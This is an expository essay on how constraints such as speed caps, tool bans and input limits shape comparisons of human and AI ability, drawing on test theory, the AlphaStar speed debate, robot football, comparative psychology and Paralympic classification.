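# Choosing constraints for comparing human and AI capability

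## What a constraint does when people and AI are compared

Researchers compare AI systems with people to track AI's progress and to decide which jobs a system can do. Usually the people and the system attempt the same task, and the researchers use their scores to draw a conclusion about some ability, such as strategic planning or medical diagnosis. The ability the researchers set out to measure is the comparison's *target competence*.

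A score rarely reflects the target competence alone. An AI system may react faster than any person, or search the web while the people work from memory. A difference that affects the score but is not part of the target competence is an *irrelevant advantage*. To remove such an advantage or measure its effect, researchers use a *constraint*, which is a limit on one side of the comparison, such as a delay before each move, a cap on actions, a restricted view or a ban on tools.

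Two contests can both have equal conditions and still measure different skills. If two people race through a page of long multiplications and the one with a calculator wins, nobody concludes that she is better at arithmetic. The organisers could take the calculator away, and the rerun would compare skill at multiplying by hand. They could also give her opponent a calculator, which would make the race just as even, but it would mostly compare how fast two people press keys.

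The effect of a constraint also depends on the questions. The calculator helps less on word problems, because the contestant still has to work out which sum to do. Test designers consider calculator use question by question. NCES's *What Does the NAEP Mathematics Assessment Measure?* describes how the main US national survey of school mathematics does this. About two-thirds of the assessment bars calculators, and its designers also sort questions into "calculator inactive" (a calculator is no use), "calculator neutral" (some students might choose to use one) and "calculator active" (very hard without one). Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a calculator does not decide what to compute, whereas an AI assistant can often produce the complete answer. This makes it much harder to write a question on which AI makes no difference.

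### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to this problem. *Competence* is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers fail to follow a sentence with too many nested clauses. They run out of working memory even though they know the grammar.

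Psychologists who study infants rely on the same idea. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they might just have poor control of their hands. So researchers tested infants without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them puppet shows in which some objects floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at those objects, as though surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so one research team raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because he was signing, the shape of his throat could not explain this failure.

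Firestone wanted comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard, which he called "species-fair". His main concern was machines that fail in strange ways, and one of the failures he cited remains under a species-fair comparison. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks of the late 2010s to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight would have handicapped the people, and both sides chose between the same two answers, so neither factor could explain the gap. The most likely explanation was a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that design.

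The same reasoning applies when the machine wins. Firestone mentions video-game systems that see the whole map at once and respond faster than any human can. Their victories are performances, and don't establish how much strategic competence the systems have. Human scores are performances too, and can be lowered by fatigue or misread instructions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

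One weakness of the distinction is that somebody has to decide which limits are superficial. Working memory is a nuisance in a test of grammar but may be a large part of what researchers want to measure in a test of planning.

### Construct-irrelevant variance

Test theory, the discipline behind school examinations and hiring tests, has its own terms for this difficulty. A *construct* is the attribute a test is meant to measure, which corresponds to the target competence. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores that comes from anything else. The psychologist Samuel Messick divided it into two kinds in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a science test is so wordy that poor readers get questions wrong even though they know the science. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when, in Messick's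 example, a musician recognises the piece in a sight-reading test.

AI systems can benefit from the same kind of luck as the musician, and from other kinds specific to AI. If a system saw the test questions or their solutions during training, its score is weak evidence of general ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also identifies fluency and length as factors that can raise the marks for AI-assisted work without any improvement in the skill being studied.

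A constraint is meant to remove construct-irrelevant variance, but it can also remove part of the attribute being tested. This is *construct underrepresentation*, Messick's other main threat to a test. For example, if an evaluator gives a self-driving system unlimited time to identify a hazard, fast hardware no longer affects the result, but the test also no longer measures the ability to identify hazards quickly, which is essential to driving.

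Schools face this choice when a student with a disability asks for extra time. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, a training module for test professionals, separates *target skills*, which the test is designed to measure, from *access skills*, which a person needs to take part, such as seeing the page or filling in the answer sheet. An adjustment should make up for weak access skills but not for weak target skills. Generous time limits are sensible when speed is not a target skill, but the wrong adjustment adds irrelevant variance of its own. Lovett suggests checking who benefits from extra time. If it helps students with disabilities and hardly anyone else, it is probably removing an obstacle. If it raises everybody's scores, the examiners should reconsider whether speed is part of what they are measuring. An evaluator of AI can similarly give the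 human participants more time, and if their scores rise to match the system's, the time limit was producing the gap.

Judging whether an advantage is irrelevant to a test requires a definition of what the test measures, and definitions are contestable. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that includes communication. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. Nobody can say whether a speed advantage is irrelevant to those tests.

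### Three claims that need different constraints

People draw at least three kinds of conclusions from these comparisons, and a constraint that suits one can invalidate another. They may conclude that an AI has a particular skill, or that a whole system, meaning a model together with its instructions and tools, gets a task done. They may also draw conclusions about consequences, such as that the system could do harm or replace a worker.

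Limits on speed show the conflict most clearly. In an invented example, a person and an AI system each spend an hour on word problems of equal difficulty. The person attempts 40 and gets 36 right, while the system attempts 400 and gets 320 right, almost nine times as many. If the system is slowed so that it can also attempt only 40, then at the same accuracy it gets 32 right, four fewer than the person.

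For a claim about skill at word problems, the slowed version is the better guide, because it shows that the person solves 90% of the problems she attempts and the system 80%. The raw totals hid this. The limit on speed still needs to be justified, though. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, treats processing speed as partly cognitive, because it depends on the strategies a system uses and on how well it connects what it knows. Speed also depends on hardware and network connections, and slowing a system removes the cognitive part along with the hardware and network part.

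The same limit misleads when the claim is that the system gets the work done, because no buyer would run the system at a tenth of its speed. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is likely to be far more useful than one that takes six hours. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they accept that this is awkwardly like saying a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. They also hold that tests of separate cognitive abilities cannot replace end-to-end tests in the setting where a system will work. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) proposed a taxonomy of fairness dimensions for games between people and AI in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They similarly concede that a very high rate of actions can look unfair in a game but be just what a real task needs.

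Choosing the wrong limit matters more when the claim is about harm. Suppose each word problem were a piece of software, and each right answer a way to break into it. The 80 failures might barely hinder an attacker, and a defender would need to know about the 320 successes. A test with the speed limit would count only 32 of them and understate the danger tenfold. A limit belongs in such a test only if it would also apply outside the test, as when a website locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

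If the question is whether a system can replace a worker, its speed counts in its favour, but somebody has to find and correct the 80 wrong answers and pay for the computing. Canaan and colleagues point out that replacement is impractical if the system costs several times as much as a person doing the same task. Messick had already made the same distinction for predictions in general, arguing that heavy reading demands spoil a test of subject knowledge but are legitimate in a test that predicts performance on a task that requires reading.

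### Kinds of constraint

Constraints differ in what they limit. An *input constraint* restricts what one side can perceive. For example, a game-playing program may receive an exact list of every object and its position, while a human player sees one screen and has to scroll or click to learn the rest. An input constraint could confine the program to that screen. An *output constraint* restricts how a side can act or answer, for example by making a program's aim less precise or by allowing only answers from a fixed list. *Time constraints* impose delays or deadlines. *Tool constraints* restrict outside help such as calculators, search engines or AI assistants. *Experience constraints* restrict what a side has learned before the test, whether through practice games, training data or hours of study. These categories overlap. For example, a cap on actions per minute limits both output and time.

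Any of these constraints can apply to the AI or to the people. Firestone describes a case of an input constraint on the AI. Researchers can make an image-recognition network misread a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and many took this as proof that networks process images in an alien way. Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to fool networks that viewed the picture through a model of the human retina. The changes that did so gave a picture of a cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog. Some of the supposed difference in how people and networks process images therefore came from differences in eyesight.

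Zhou and Firestone applied the network's constraint to people. A network had labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but it could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance. This modest evidence suggests that the restricted answers had made people and networks look more different than they were, but it does not show that they see such images alike.

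Recent evaluations of language models often constrain the human participants because their scores are the *human baseline*, which the AI's score is compared against. The volunteers for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks, worked with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators or web search, to match the conditions for the models. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, constrained people less. It gave them a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant, so it compares an AI system with a person who has AI help.

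*TasteVal* (2026) tests research taste, roughly the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The human experts had the same computing budget and time as the AI systems, and the same AI model wrote the code for both, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This equalised coding and left the judgement to each side. The organisers also increased the experts' experience by paying them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. Reducing experience is harder because, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, a driver looking out for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else she knows.

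The timing of a constraint also matters for an AI system. Researchers can impose it during training, so that the system learns to work within it, or only at the test. A constraint imposed only at the test removes the advantage it targets but also puts the system in an unfamiliar situation, so the drop in score combines both effects. Firestone gives the example of image networks that learned from clean pictures and then did far worse than people on noisy ones.

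Constraining the training instead of the test can give a different result. Many networks answered "elephant" when shown a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture was useless as a clue, and these networks answered "cat". The networks could have learned to use shape before, but ordinary training had never required it. So a constraint at the test estimates how far a finished system relies on an advantage, while a constraint in training shows what a system of that design can learn to do without it. People also need time to adapt. The US mathematics survey trains its youngest students on the calculator it gives them and lets older students bring the model they use in class.

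Disability sport and handicapping are useful models because both have long had to choose which differences between competitors to offset, and they choose differently. Disability sport uses selective classification, which groups athletes by how much an impairment (a loss of body function or structure) affects their event, so that skill decides the result. A golf handicap offsets differences in players' past scores whatever their cause, including skill.

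## Arguments about what makes a comparison fair

People who object to a contest between a person and a machine usually call it unfair. Canaan and colleagues started from the common view in sport and games that a contest is unfair if one side gets a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not affect the game. For example, it would be unfair to give chess players extra pieces for lifting heavier weights, but it is fair for the stronger athlete to win at weightlifting. They reviewed what researchers and journalists had written about machines playing everything from backgammon to video games, and sorted the usual complaints into seven dimensions.

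| Dimension | What the two sides would need to share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information, through equivalent senses | A program receives every unit's health as a number, while a person has to click on each unit to see it |
| Output | The same actions, reaction speed and precision | A program names its target directly, while a person has to steer a mouse |
| Experience | The same amount of practice, under the same conditions | A program can play far more practice games than a person has time for |
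| Knowledge | The same access to knowledge that others have compiled | A chess computer looks up openings and endgames in a database |
| Compute | The same computational power | A computer examines far more positions than a person can |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, fatigue and other states | A chess champion needs rest, while a computer does not |
| Common sense | The same background knowledge of the world | A person guesses that coins are worth collecting and that fire is dangerous |

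Organisers of contests between people set explicit rules for input and output, through weight classes, disability classes and bans on certain drugs. They usually treat the other five as part of a player's skill. People praise a chess player who calculates further ahead than her opponent or copes better with pressure, but the same advantage can look unfair in a machine.

### The impossibility argument

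Canaan and colleagues argue that a contest can be fair on all seven dimensions only if the machine is essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experiences. They also show the problems with the more obvious remedies for unfairness.

One way to make a comparison fairer is to give the person what the machine has. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used tables of openings and endgames and searched through possible future moves. Kasparov could have had the same tables, and some spare boards for trying out moves. But there is no obvious point to stop adding aids. Eventually the person has a complete chess program too, and the same algorithm chooses the moves for both sides.

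The opposite remedy is to ban the machine's unfair techniques. But critics can describe any technique a computer uses as mere calculation, and by that standard no victory would count as real mastery. Differences in emotion are even harder to remove. Programmers could add random errors to a machine's judgement at tense moments, but this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

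This is a good argument against complete fairness. It also supports Canaan and colleagues' larger point that success in a single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. It is much weaker against a conclusion about one skill. Two people never match on all seven dimensions either, yet a long series of games can show which of them is better at chess. If a machine did match a person in experience, knowledge, computing power and everything else in the table, the two could differ only a little in skill, because skill in most games consists largely of those things.

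For a conclusion about one skill, a difference between the human and the machine matters only if it could have produced the result in place of that skill. Many differences could not have done so. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on a human assistant to place its stones, but Canaan and colleagues point out that a camera and a robotic arm would hardly have made it a better Go player or the match fairer. A difference that favours the loser cannot explain the result either. For example, faster reactions cannot explain a machine's loss, and a machine's win at an unfamiliar game is more impressive if it lacks the common sense that helps people.

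That usually leaves the winner with a short list of irrelevant advantages, which researchers can deal with one at a time. Canaan and colleagues allow for this approach. They see some value in unequal contests, and they observe that further research after a famous result often makes the system less reliant on very fast reactions or on human expertise.

The impossibility argument is stronger when the target competence is broad. If the target is general intelligence, it's hard to say which of the seven dimensions are part of it and which are advantages to remove.

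### Speed as skill or confounder

Speed is the most disputed of these advantages. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. When DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players in 2018, many observers complained that it had won by controlling its army faster and more accurately than any person could.

Some experienced players thought this complaint misunderstood the game. They said that being good at StarCraft means working out the right action very quickly. After years of practice, a professional finds in a fraction of a second a move that takes a weak player seconds to find. Professionals can also click much faster than they normally do, for instance when they flick aimlessly between groups of units, so hand speed doesn't limit them. The players compared this with speed chess. A person who plays speed chess against a strong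 program loses because the program finds good moves faster, and moving her pieces more quickly would make little difference. They predicted that an AI system with a mouse, a keyboard and human-like motor control would still make most of the moves that looked inhuman.

The other side replied that the purpose of a speed limit is to remove a confounder, a second possible explanation for the result, and has little to do with fairness. A large army of Stalkers, one of the game's units, would normally lose to a large army of Immortals, but it can win if the player controls each Stalker fast enough. A player with that much control can win without choosing the right army, scouting the opponent or adapting its plan, so its wins are poor evidence that it can do these things. These skills were a large part of the reason for studying the game.

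Both sides may be right about the facts. If thinking is the bottleneck for people, then capping the machine at the human rate of actions also removes some of its advantage in thinking. That is a reason to reject the cap for a claim about StarCraft as a whole, but it matters less for a claim about long-term planning, because quick tactical thinking, like fast action, is not long-term planning. Some players went further and suggested that anyone interested in planning should choose a game that rewards speed less.

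The cap is also hard to set, because a test of bare clicking speed would not show how fast a person can act in a game, where almost every click involves a decision. A player who pulls damaged units out of a battle, for example, first has to see which ones are in danger. One answer is to set the machine's limits slightly below the human level. If the machine still wins, speed is an unlikely explanation, but a loss is ambiguous because the limits may have been too harsh. Another suggestion was to delay all the machine's orders by 400 to 500 milliseconds rather than try to match human speed. The delay would make fast clicking less useful and require the machine to plan further ahead.

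Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count speed as an ability in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a widely used theory of human intelligence, they divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each. One is speed at simple cognitive tasks, including reacting, reading and comparing two things. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored 3% for speed, although their total scores were 27% and 57%. By this measure, neither model was faster than people at every task.

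This scoring system addresses part of the objection to speed by scoring planning and speed separately, so quick reactions cannot hide poor planning as they can in StarCraft. It is still awkward to separate the mind from the machinery. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and leave out its "actuators or sensors", but one of their speed tasks is to move a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. This is close to the advantage AlphaStar's critics wanted to remove.

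### Preserving the essence of the game

Robot football raises the same problem with bodies. RoboCup is a large annual robotics competition. According to RoboCup's *Pushing the State-Of-The-Art*, its ultimate goal is for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winners under the official FIFA rules by the middle of the century. Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) describes several changes the organisers have made to RoboCup's leagues to bring that goal closer.

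Following the official rules would not be enough to make a football match between robots and humans fair. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The human in the loop* that FIFA does not restrict the size or shape of players. A robot the size of the goal could stand in it and never concede, and another could fire the ball into the corner of the net from a cannon. Such a team might win every match, but nobody would be very impressed. The rules do not cover such players because no human could be one.

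Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, looked for limits that would preserve the essence of the game. Their test is whether most people, if the robots won, would agree that they had won at football and not at a similar game. They therefore proposed that the robots should not be too fast, strong or precise to count as human-like. Teammates should differ somewhat in their abilities and communicate only through sounds that people can hear. They also considered limits on the robots' coach, to put it on a similar footing to a human coach.

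These limits preserve the problems that make football difficult. Passing matters partly because no player can run twice as fast as everyone else. Teamwork is hard because eleven players have to coordinate while each sees only part of the pitch, and most of that difficulty would disappear if a single program controlled all eleven robots. The limits don't have to make robots match human players exactly. Humans run at different speeds, so a robot only has to stay within a range where the game still poses the same problems. The same reasoning supports limiting AlphaStar, because its superhuman control made the choice of army matter less.

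One weakness of the test is that it relies on what most people would accept, and people can mistake familiar play for good play. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon played certain opening rolls differently from the way experts favoured. Later analysis showed that the program's plays were better, and they became standard. A rule that required machines to play in a recognisable style would have excluded that discovery, so it's safer to limit a machine's body or interface than its choice of moves. The test also sets no numerical limits. Under it, a robot must not be too fast, but the organisers still have to choose a maximum speed.

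### Equating conditions and varying them

Psychologists who want to compare animal species fairly have the same difficulty. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, explained why they cannot simply make the conditions equal.

One of Bitterman's examples concerned disappointing rewards. Rats that have learned to run a maze for bran mash, a food they like, perform worse after a switch to sunflower seeds than rats that have only ever received the seeds. Goldfish showed no such effect, and kept striking a target as quickly as before when researchers cut their reward from 40 worms to four. This could mean that the two species learn about rewards differently. But rats do not show the effect either when their motivation is low, so perhaps the goldfish weren't hungry enough. To rule this out by equating conditions, a researcher would need to know how hungry a goldfish must be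 to match a hungry rat, and Bitterman knew of no way to find out.

His alternative was to vary the conditions systematically and see whether the difference between the species survived. Once food stops, rats that had received it on a random half of their trials usually keep trying for longer than rats that had received it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern. Researchers kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier, and in both conditions the fish that had received food every time persisted for longer. A difference in hunger is therefore unlikely to explain why the fish and the rats behaved differently. Researchers can test other possible explanations, such as the attractiveness of the reward or the effort of responding, in the same way.

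Nobody had to work out which level of hunger in a fish is equivalent to a given level in a rat. The same approach can settle arguments about AI. For example, researchers might want to know whether an AI system's wins over professionals in a real-time game depend on its fast reactions. Some might think a delay of 200 milliseconds would make its reactions human-like, while others might favor 350. Instead of agreeing on a figure, they can run matches at a series of delays from 150 to 400 milliseconds. If the system wins most of its games at every delay, it is ahead whichever estimate is right. If its win rate falls below half at 250 milliseconds, the conclusion depends on the disputed figure, and the researchers can report where the lead disappears. A plot of performance against the strength of a constraint is called a *dose-response curve*.

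The method still assumes that the range includes the true human equivalent and that the settings are close enough together that nothing different happens between them. Two levels of hunger are rather few by that standard. Bitterman also admitted that systematic variation takes a lot of work, because variables can interact. For example, a delay might hurt an AI system only when its view is also restricted, so constraints have to be tested together, and five constraints at four settings each make 1,024 combinations. His compromise was to test a sample of the combinations, concentrating on variables already known to matter, though that sample could be too small.

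Bitterman added that an effect has to be dependable in one species before its absence in another means much. Extra training on a task sometimes helps rats learn the reverse of it later, but usually doesn't, so two experiments in which fish did not benefit prove little. Similarly, if people beat an AI system only in a few settings, a test in which they don't is weak evidence that the system has caught up.

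Research on pigeons and monkeys shows that comparing species at a single training setting can mislead. For decades, many researchers doubted that pigeons could learn the abstract concept of "same" and "different" from pairs of pictures. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, by Katz, Wright and Bodily, describes experiments that increased the number of training pictures from 8 to 128 for monkeys and from 8 to 1,024 for pigeons, and tested the animals on new pictures after each stage. Monkeys were as accurate with new pictures as with familiar ones once they had trained on 128, and pigeons once they had trained on 256. A study that stopped at 128 would have found that monkeys fully master the concept and pigeons do not. Other pigeons trained for just as long on only the original eight pictures and could not apply the concept to new ones, so the improvement came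 from the variety of pictures, not the amount of practice.

Those researchers also matched conditions where they could, for instance by showing pigeons smaller pictures so that the images filled the same visual angle. Some differences remained. The pigeons had to peck the first picture 20 times before making a choice, while rhesus monkeys had to touch it 10 times and capuchin monkeys not at all. Katz and colleagues accept that it is unclear how this affected the comparison.

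Systematic variation is still a standard technique, and Abramson's *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (2023) teaches it as a way to evaluate competing explanations. But it mainly eliminates explanations. A curve can show that speed does not account for an AI system's lead without showing what does. Innis and Staddon's *What Should Comparative Psychology Compare?* (1989) suggested that psychologists compare the mechanisms behind behaviour instead of performances.

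### Fair equality of opportunity

The constraints discussed so far are meant to help us learn something, but in sport, organisers can also owe constraints to the athletes. The philosopher Sigmund Loland gives the most influential account of this. Under his principle of *fair equality of opportunity*, organisers should eliminate or compensate for inequalities that significantly and systematically affect performance and that competitors cannot reasonably control. Loland uses the principle to justify weight classes in boxing, because he regards body size as largely outside an athlete's control. Strength and endurance respond to training, so they can be allowed to decide the result. In *Fairness, Technology and the Ethics of Paralympic Sport Classification*, McNamee, Parnell and Vanlandewijck (2021) extend the principle to prosthetic limbs and other equipment, so that equipment does not count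 for more than physical prowess.

Binney (2025), in *Fair Equality of Opportunity, Luck Egalitarianism and Categories in Sport*, objects that Loland misreads John Rawls, the political philosopher who formulated the original principle. Rawls wanted people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it to have the same prospects, whatever their social background, but he did not want to cancel out differences in talent. Binney also thinks that Loland's principle poorly describes championships such as the Olympics. Hardly anyone could run a marathon in about two hours, however hard they trained, and spectators admire the few who can, even though they did nothing to earn their physical gifts. In Binney's view, championships have categories to answer "athletically interesting questions", such as how fast a woman can run 100 metres or how much a small man can lift.

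A machine has no claim to fair treatment, so only some of these reasons apply to it. Loland's appeal to control does not, because it fails to separate an irrelevant advantage from the target competence. An AI system did nothing to earn its fast reactions or its strategic skill, since both came from its developers' choices about hardware and training. If the principle concerns what the system can control, organisers would have to remove both. If it concerns what the developers can control, both would stay, because the developers could have built a slower system.

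Loland's earlier work gives a more useful reason. Organisers standardise running tracks and make football teams change ends at half-time because the surface and the position of the sun are not part of the ability that the contest assesses. Binney prefers this explanation to the one based on control. It does not depend on what anybody deserves, so it applies as easily to a program's direct feed of game data as to a following wind. Loland also recommends that organisers allocate a condition by lot when they cannot standardise it, and evaluators can do the same with starting positions or the order of tasks.

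Binney's own explanation also works for machines, and it allows several comparisons to be legitimate at once. Organisers can define categories largely as they choose, provided they use characteristics that influence performance. Boxing could have classes for reach, but not for hair colour. Evaluators could enter the same AI system in an open category and in one with a speed limit. The open category would show how well the system plays, and the limited one would better indicate how well it plans. After seeing the results, developers could pick whichever category makes their system look best, so evaluators should decide beforehand which question they are asking.

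Binney also describes contests that compensate for one disadvantage and leave all other differences alone. World Athletics, which governs track and field, refuses to authorise a running prosthesis if it would make an athlete better than they would have been without the impairment. A speed limit on an AI system similarly targets a single advantage. However, an AI system has no natural speed to use as a baseline, so evaluators have to choose one, usually human speed.

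The people in these comparisons can still have a claim to fair treatment. McNamee and colleagues borrow a theory of equal opportunity that covers the stakes of a competition as well as its rules and the competitors' circumstances beforehand. If a professional player risks prize money or her ranking against a machine, she can reasonably object to its advantages, even if researchers know exactly how much each one contributes. A paid laboratory volunteer who knows about the advantages has much less reason to object, so researchers are freer to choose unequal conditions when they would learn more that way.

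## How disability sport decides which differences to remove

Disability sport has had to turn ideas about fairness into rules that officials can apply. In a process called *classification*, officials decide who may enter a para sport and which athletes compete against each other. The International Paralympic Committee (IPC) sets the principles in its *IPC Classification Code* (2025), and each sport's international federation writes its own system that follows them.

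### From diagnosis to evidence

Paralympic sport began in the 1940s as an extension of rehabilitation, and its first classes followed the departments of a rehabilitation hospital. *Position Statement on background and scientific rationale for classification in Paralympic sport* (Tweedy and Vanlandewijck, 2009), which the International Paralympic Committee adopted as its official position, describes this history. Athletes with spinal cord injuries, amputations and brain impairments had separate classes, and an athlete's diagnosis put them in the same class for every sport. A wheelchair racer whose legs were weak after a spinal injury could not race against one who had lost both legs above the knee, although their impairments limited them about equally in pushing a wheelchair.

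From the late 1970s, sports began adopting *functional* systems, which group athletes by how much an impairment affects them in a particular sport. Those two wheelchair racers now share a class. An athlete who has lost both arms below the elbow is classed as more severely limited in swimming than in running. In 1989 the organisers of the Barcelona Paralympics agreed to require functional systems in every sport at the 1992 Games. Many sports had not started to develop one and had little research to draw on, so they relied on expert opinion.

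Tweedy and Vanlandewijck wanted evidence to replace opinion, but evidence can only show that a system works if the system has a clear purpose. Many sports promised only "fair and equitable competition". The position stand proposes the more specific purpose of promoting participation by minimising the impact of impairment on the outcome of competition. Athletes should win because they trained or coped with pressure better, not because their impairments limit them less.

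This purpose leaves many inequalities in place. Height and long arms help a discus thrower, and nobody can acquire them by training, but Tweedy and Vanlandewijck want athletes who have them to keep their advantage. They therefore reject classes based on an athlete's potential. They also reject classes based on how well an athlete functions, because fitness and motivation affect that too. An AI evaluator can be equally specific by aiming "to remove the advantage of faster reactions", which somebody can check, instead of "to make the match fair".

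### Selective and performance classification

Fair competition is an ambiguous aim partly because sport has two ways of producing it. *Performance classification* groups competitors by how well they perform, as golf handicaps and martial arts belts do. *Selective classification* groups them by a factor that strongly predicts performance, such as age, sex or body weight.

The two systems treat improvement differently. A judo fighter who trains hard earns a higher belt but stays in the same weight division, where her training makes her more likely to win. The IPC chose selective classification because, if it grouped athletes by performance, those who trained well would move up to face opponents with less severe limitations and lose the benefit of their training.

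The choice of system also affects how it can be checked. Close results help to validate a performance system, which aims to group people who perform equally well. They are much less useful for checking a selective system, which controls for only one or a few factors. Tweedy and Vanlandewijck give a hypothetical example from rowing, where a lightweight crew must average less than 70 kg and no member may weigh more than 72.5 kg. An excellent lightweight crew might beat its nearest rivals by three boat lengths all season, and even row faster than some heavyweight crews. This would not show that the crew was in the wrong class, which an official could determine only by weighing the rowers.

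In wheelchair racing, the world records get faster from the most impaired class to the least impaired. This pattern is also weak evidence that classifiers have judged impairments correctly, because it would appear even if they had simply put the faster racers in the less impaired classes.

For the same reason, an even match does not show that a constraint on an AI system was well chosen. Suppose evaluators lengthen a system's reaction delay until it wins half its games against professionals. They could do this with almost any system that started out ahead, whether its lead came from fast reactions or good planning. A system that keeps winning with a human-like delay may just be the better planner, like the lightweight crew that beats everyone. Just as officials weigh rowers, evaluators would have to measure the reaction times of the system and the people to check the delay.

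### Building a system

Once a sport has stated its purpose, it decides which impairments are eligible. Researchers then develop measures of each impairment and of the *activity limitation* it causes, meaning the difficulty an athlete has doing the sport's activities. Finally, they test a large sample of athletes to find how strongly the two kinds of measures are related.

The choice of eligible impairments rests partly on tradition. The IPC recognises five physical impairments, vision impairment and intellectual impairment. It excludes pain, hearing loss and impaired heart function, among others. It limits the list to impairments that have historically been part of the Paralympic movement and that meet criteria such as being measurable. Researchers can measure how much a difference affects results, but somebody still has to decide whether the sport should offset it.

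A good measure isolates one impairment. A tapping test of coordination, for example, should require little strength or balance. The measure should also predict as much of an athlete's performance as possible. For wheelchair racers, this means testing elbows rather than ankles, with the athlete seated. A single push against a wall, which uses the wrist, elbow and shoulder together, is likely to predict more than a separate test of each joint.

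Measures of impairment should also change little with training. Many athletes do explosive jumping drills, so a test of explosive power could make a well-trained runner look less impaired than an untrained one with the same injury, and the trained runner might be put in a harder class. Tweedy and Vanlandewijck prefer tests of isometric strength, in which the athlete pushes or pulls without moving, because athletes rarely train it and power training does not seem to improve it. Training can still affect the results, since partly paralysed muscles weaken with disuse and strengthen with exercise. Classifiers can add a test such as the standing broad jump to help judge how well trained a runner is.

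Mann and Ravensbergen (2018) apply the same requirement to eyesight in the *Joint Position Stand on the Sport-Specific Classification of Athletes with Vision Impairment*. Some swimmers learn to feel for the lane ropes, and may even learn to sense the waves that bounce off them, so testing vision by asking swimmers to swim in a straight line would penalise the people who had adapted best. General tests, such as reading letters on a chart, are safer if research shows that their results are related to performance in the sport.

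Evaluators of AI would repeat the mistake in the swimming test if they estimated a system's reaction speed from how well it fought battles in StarCraft, because winning a battle also takes skill. Timing the system's response to a simple signal would be better.

Athletes can also cheat on a test by not trying, because appearing more impaired may put them in an easier class. The IPC's examples of such misrepresentation include athletes who tire themselves out before an assessment. Classifiers can suspend a session if they think an athlete is holding back, and they may watch the athlete compete to see whether the performance matches the tests. If it does not, they must repeat part of the assessment before they can change the class, according to the IPC's (2024) *Summary of Changes* to the Code. After a consultation on track athletics for athletes with vision impairment, Allen, Dolan and colleagues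 (2023) concluded that misrepresentation still needed particular attention. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to understate its system's speed if systems that tested as slow received a more generous speed limit.

To measure activity limitation, researchers have to standardise the activity. For example, wheelchair racers might all accelerate from a standstill and then hold their top speed, in the same position and with the same equipment. If each athlete used their own strapping, the researchers would no longer be comparing them on the same activity.

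The results may suggest where one class should end and the next begin. In the position stand's hypothetical data, athletes with an impairment score of ten finish a race in 100 seconds, those with a score of eight in 90, and those with a score of seven in 60, so a boundary belongs between seven and eight. Where performance changes steadily, the boundaries are harder to justify. Tweedy and Vanlandewijck recommend making each class as broad as possible without putting its most impaired members at a significant disadvantage. They oppose merging classes just because few athletes have entered.

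A dose-response curve for an AI system can have similar steps, and the exact length of a delay matters most near one of them.

### Adding up different impairments

Many athletes have a combination of impairments that no class description fits. In wheelchair racing, class T53 is for people with normal arms but little or no strength in the trunk. People in T52 have weaker arms as well, while those in T54 have normal arms and at least some trunk strength. Tweedy and Vanlandewijck consider a racer with a partial injury to the spinal cord in the neck, who has weak arms but some strength in the trunk. She could belong in any of the three classes, depending on whether her weak arms slow her more than her trunk strength helps her. When the position stand appeared, no research could settle this problem of *weighting*, and classifiers relied on their judgement.

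A further problem is *aggregation*, or how to combine measurements when an athlete has two types of impairment. Another racer might have no trunk strength and an elbow that does not fully straighten. Classifiers measure the elbow's movement in degrees and muscle strength on a scale from 0 to 5, so they cannot simply add the two numbers.

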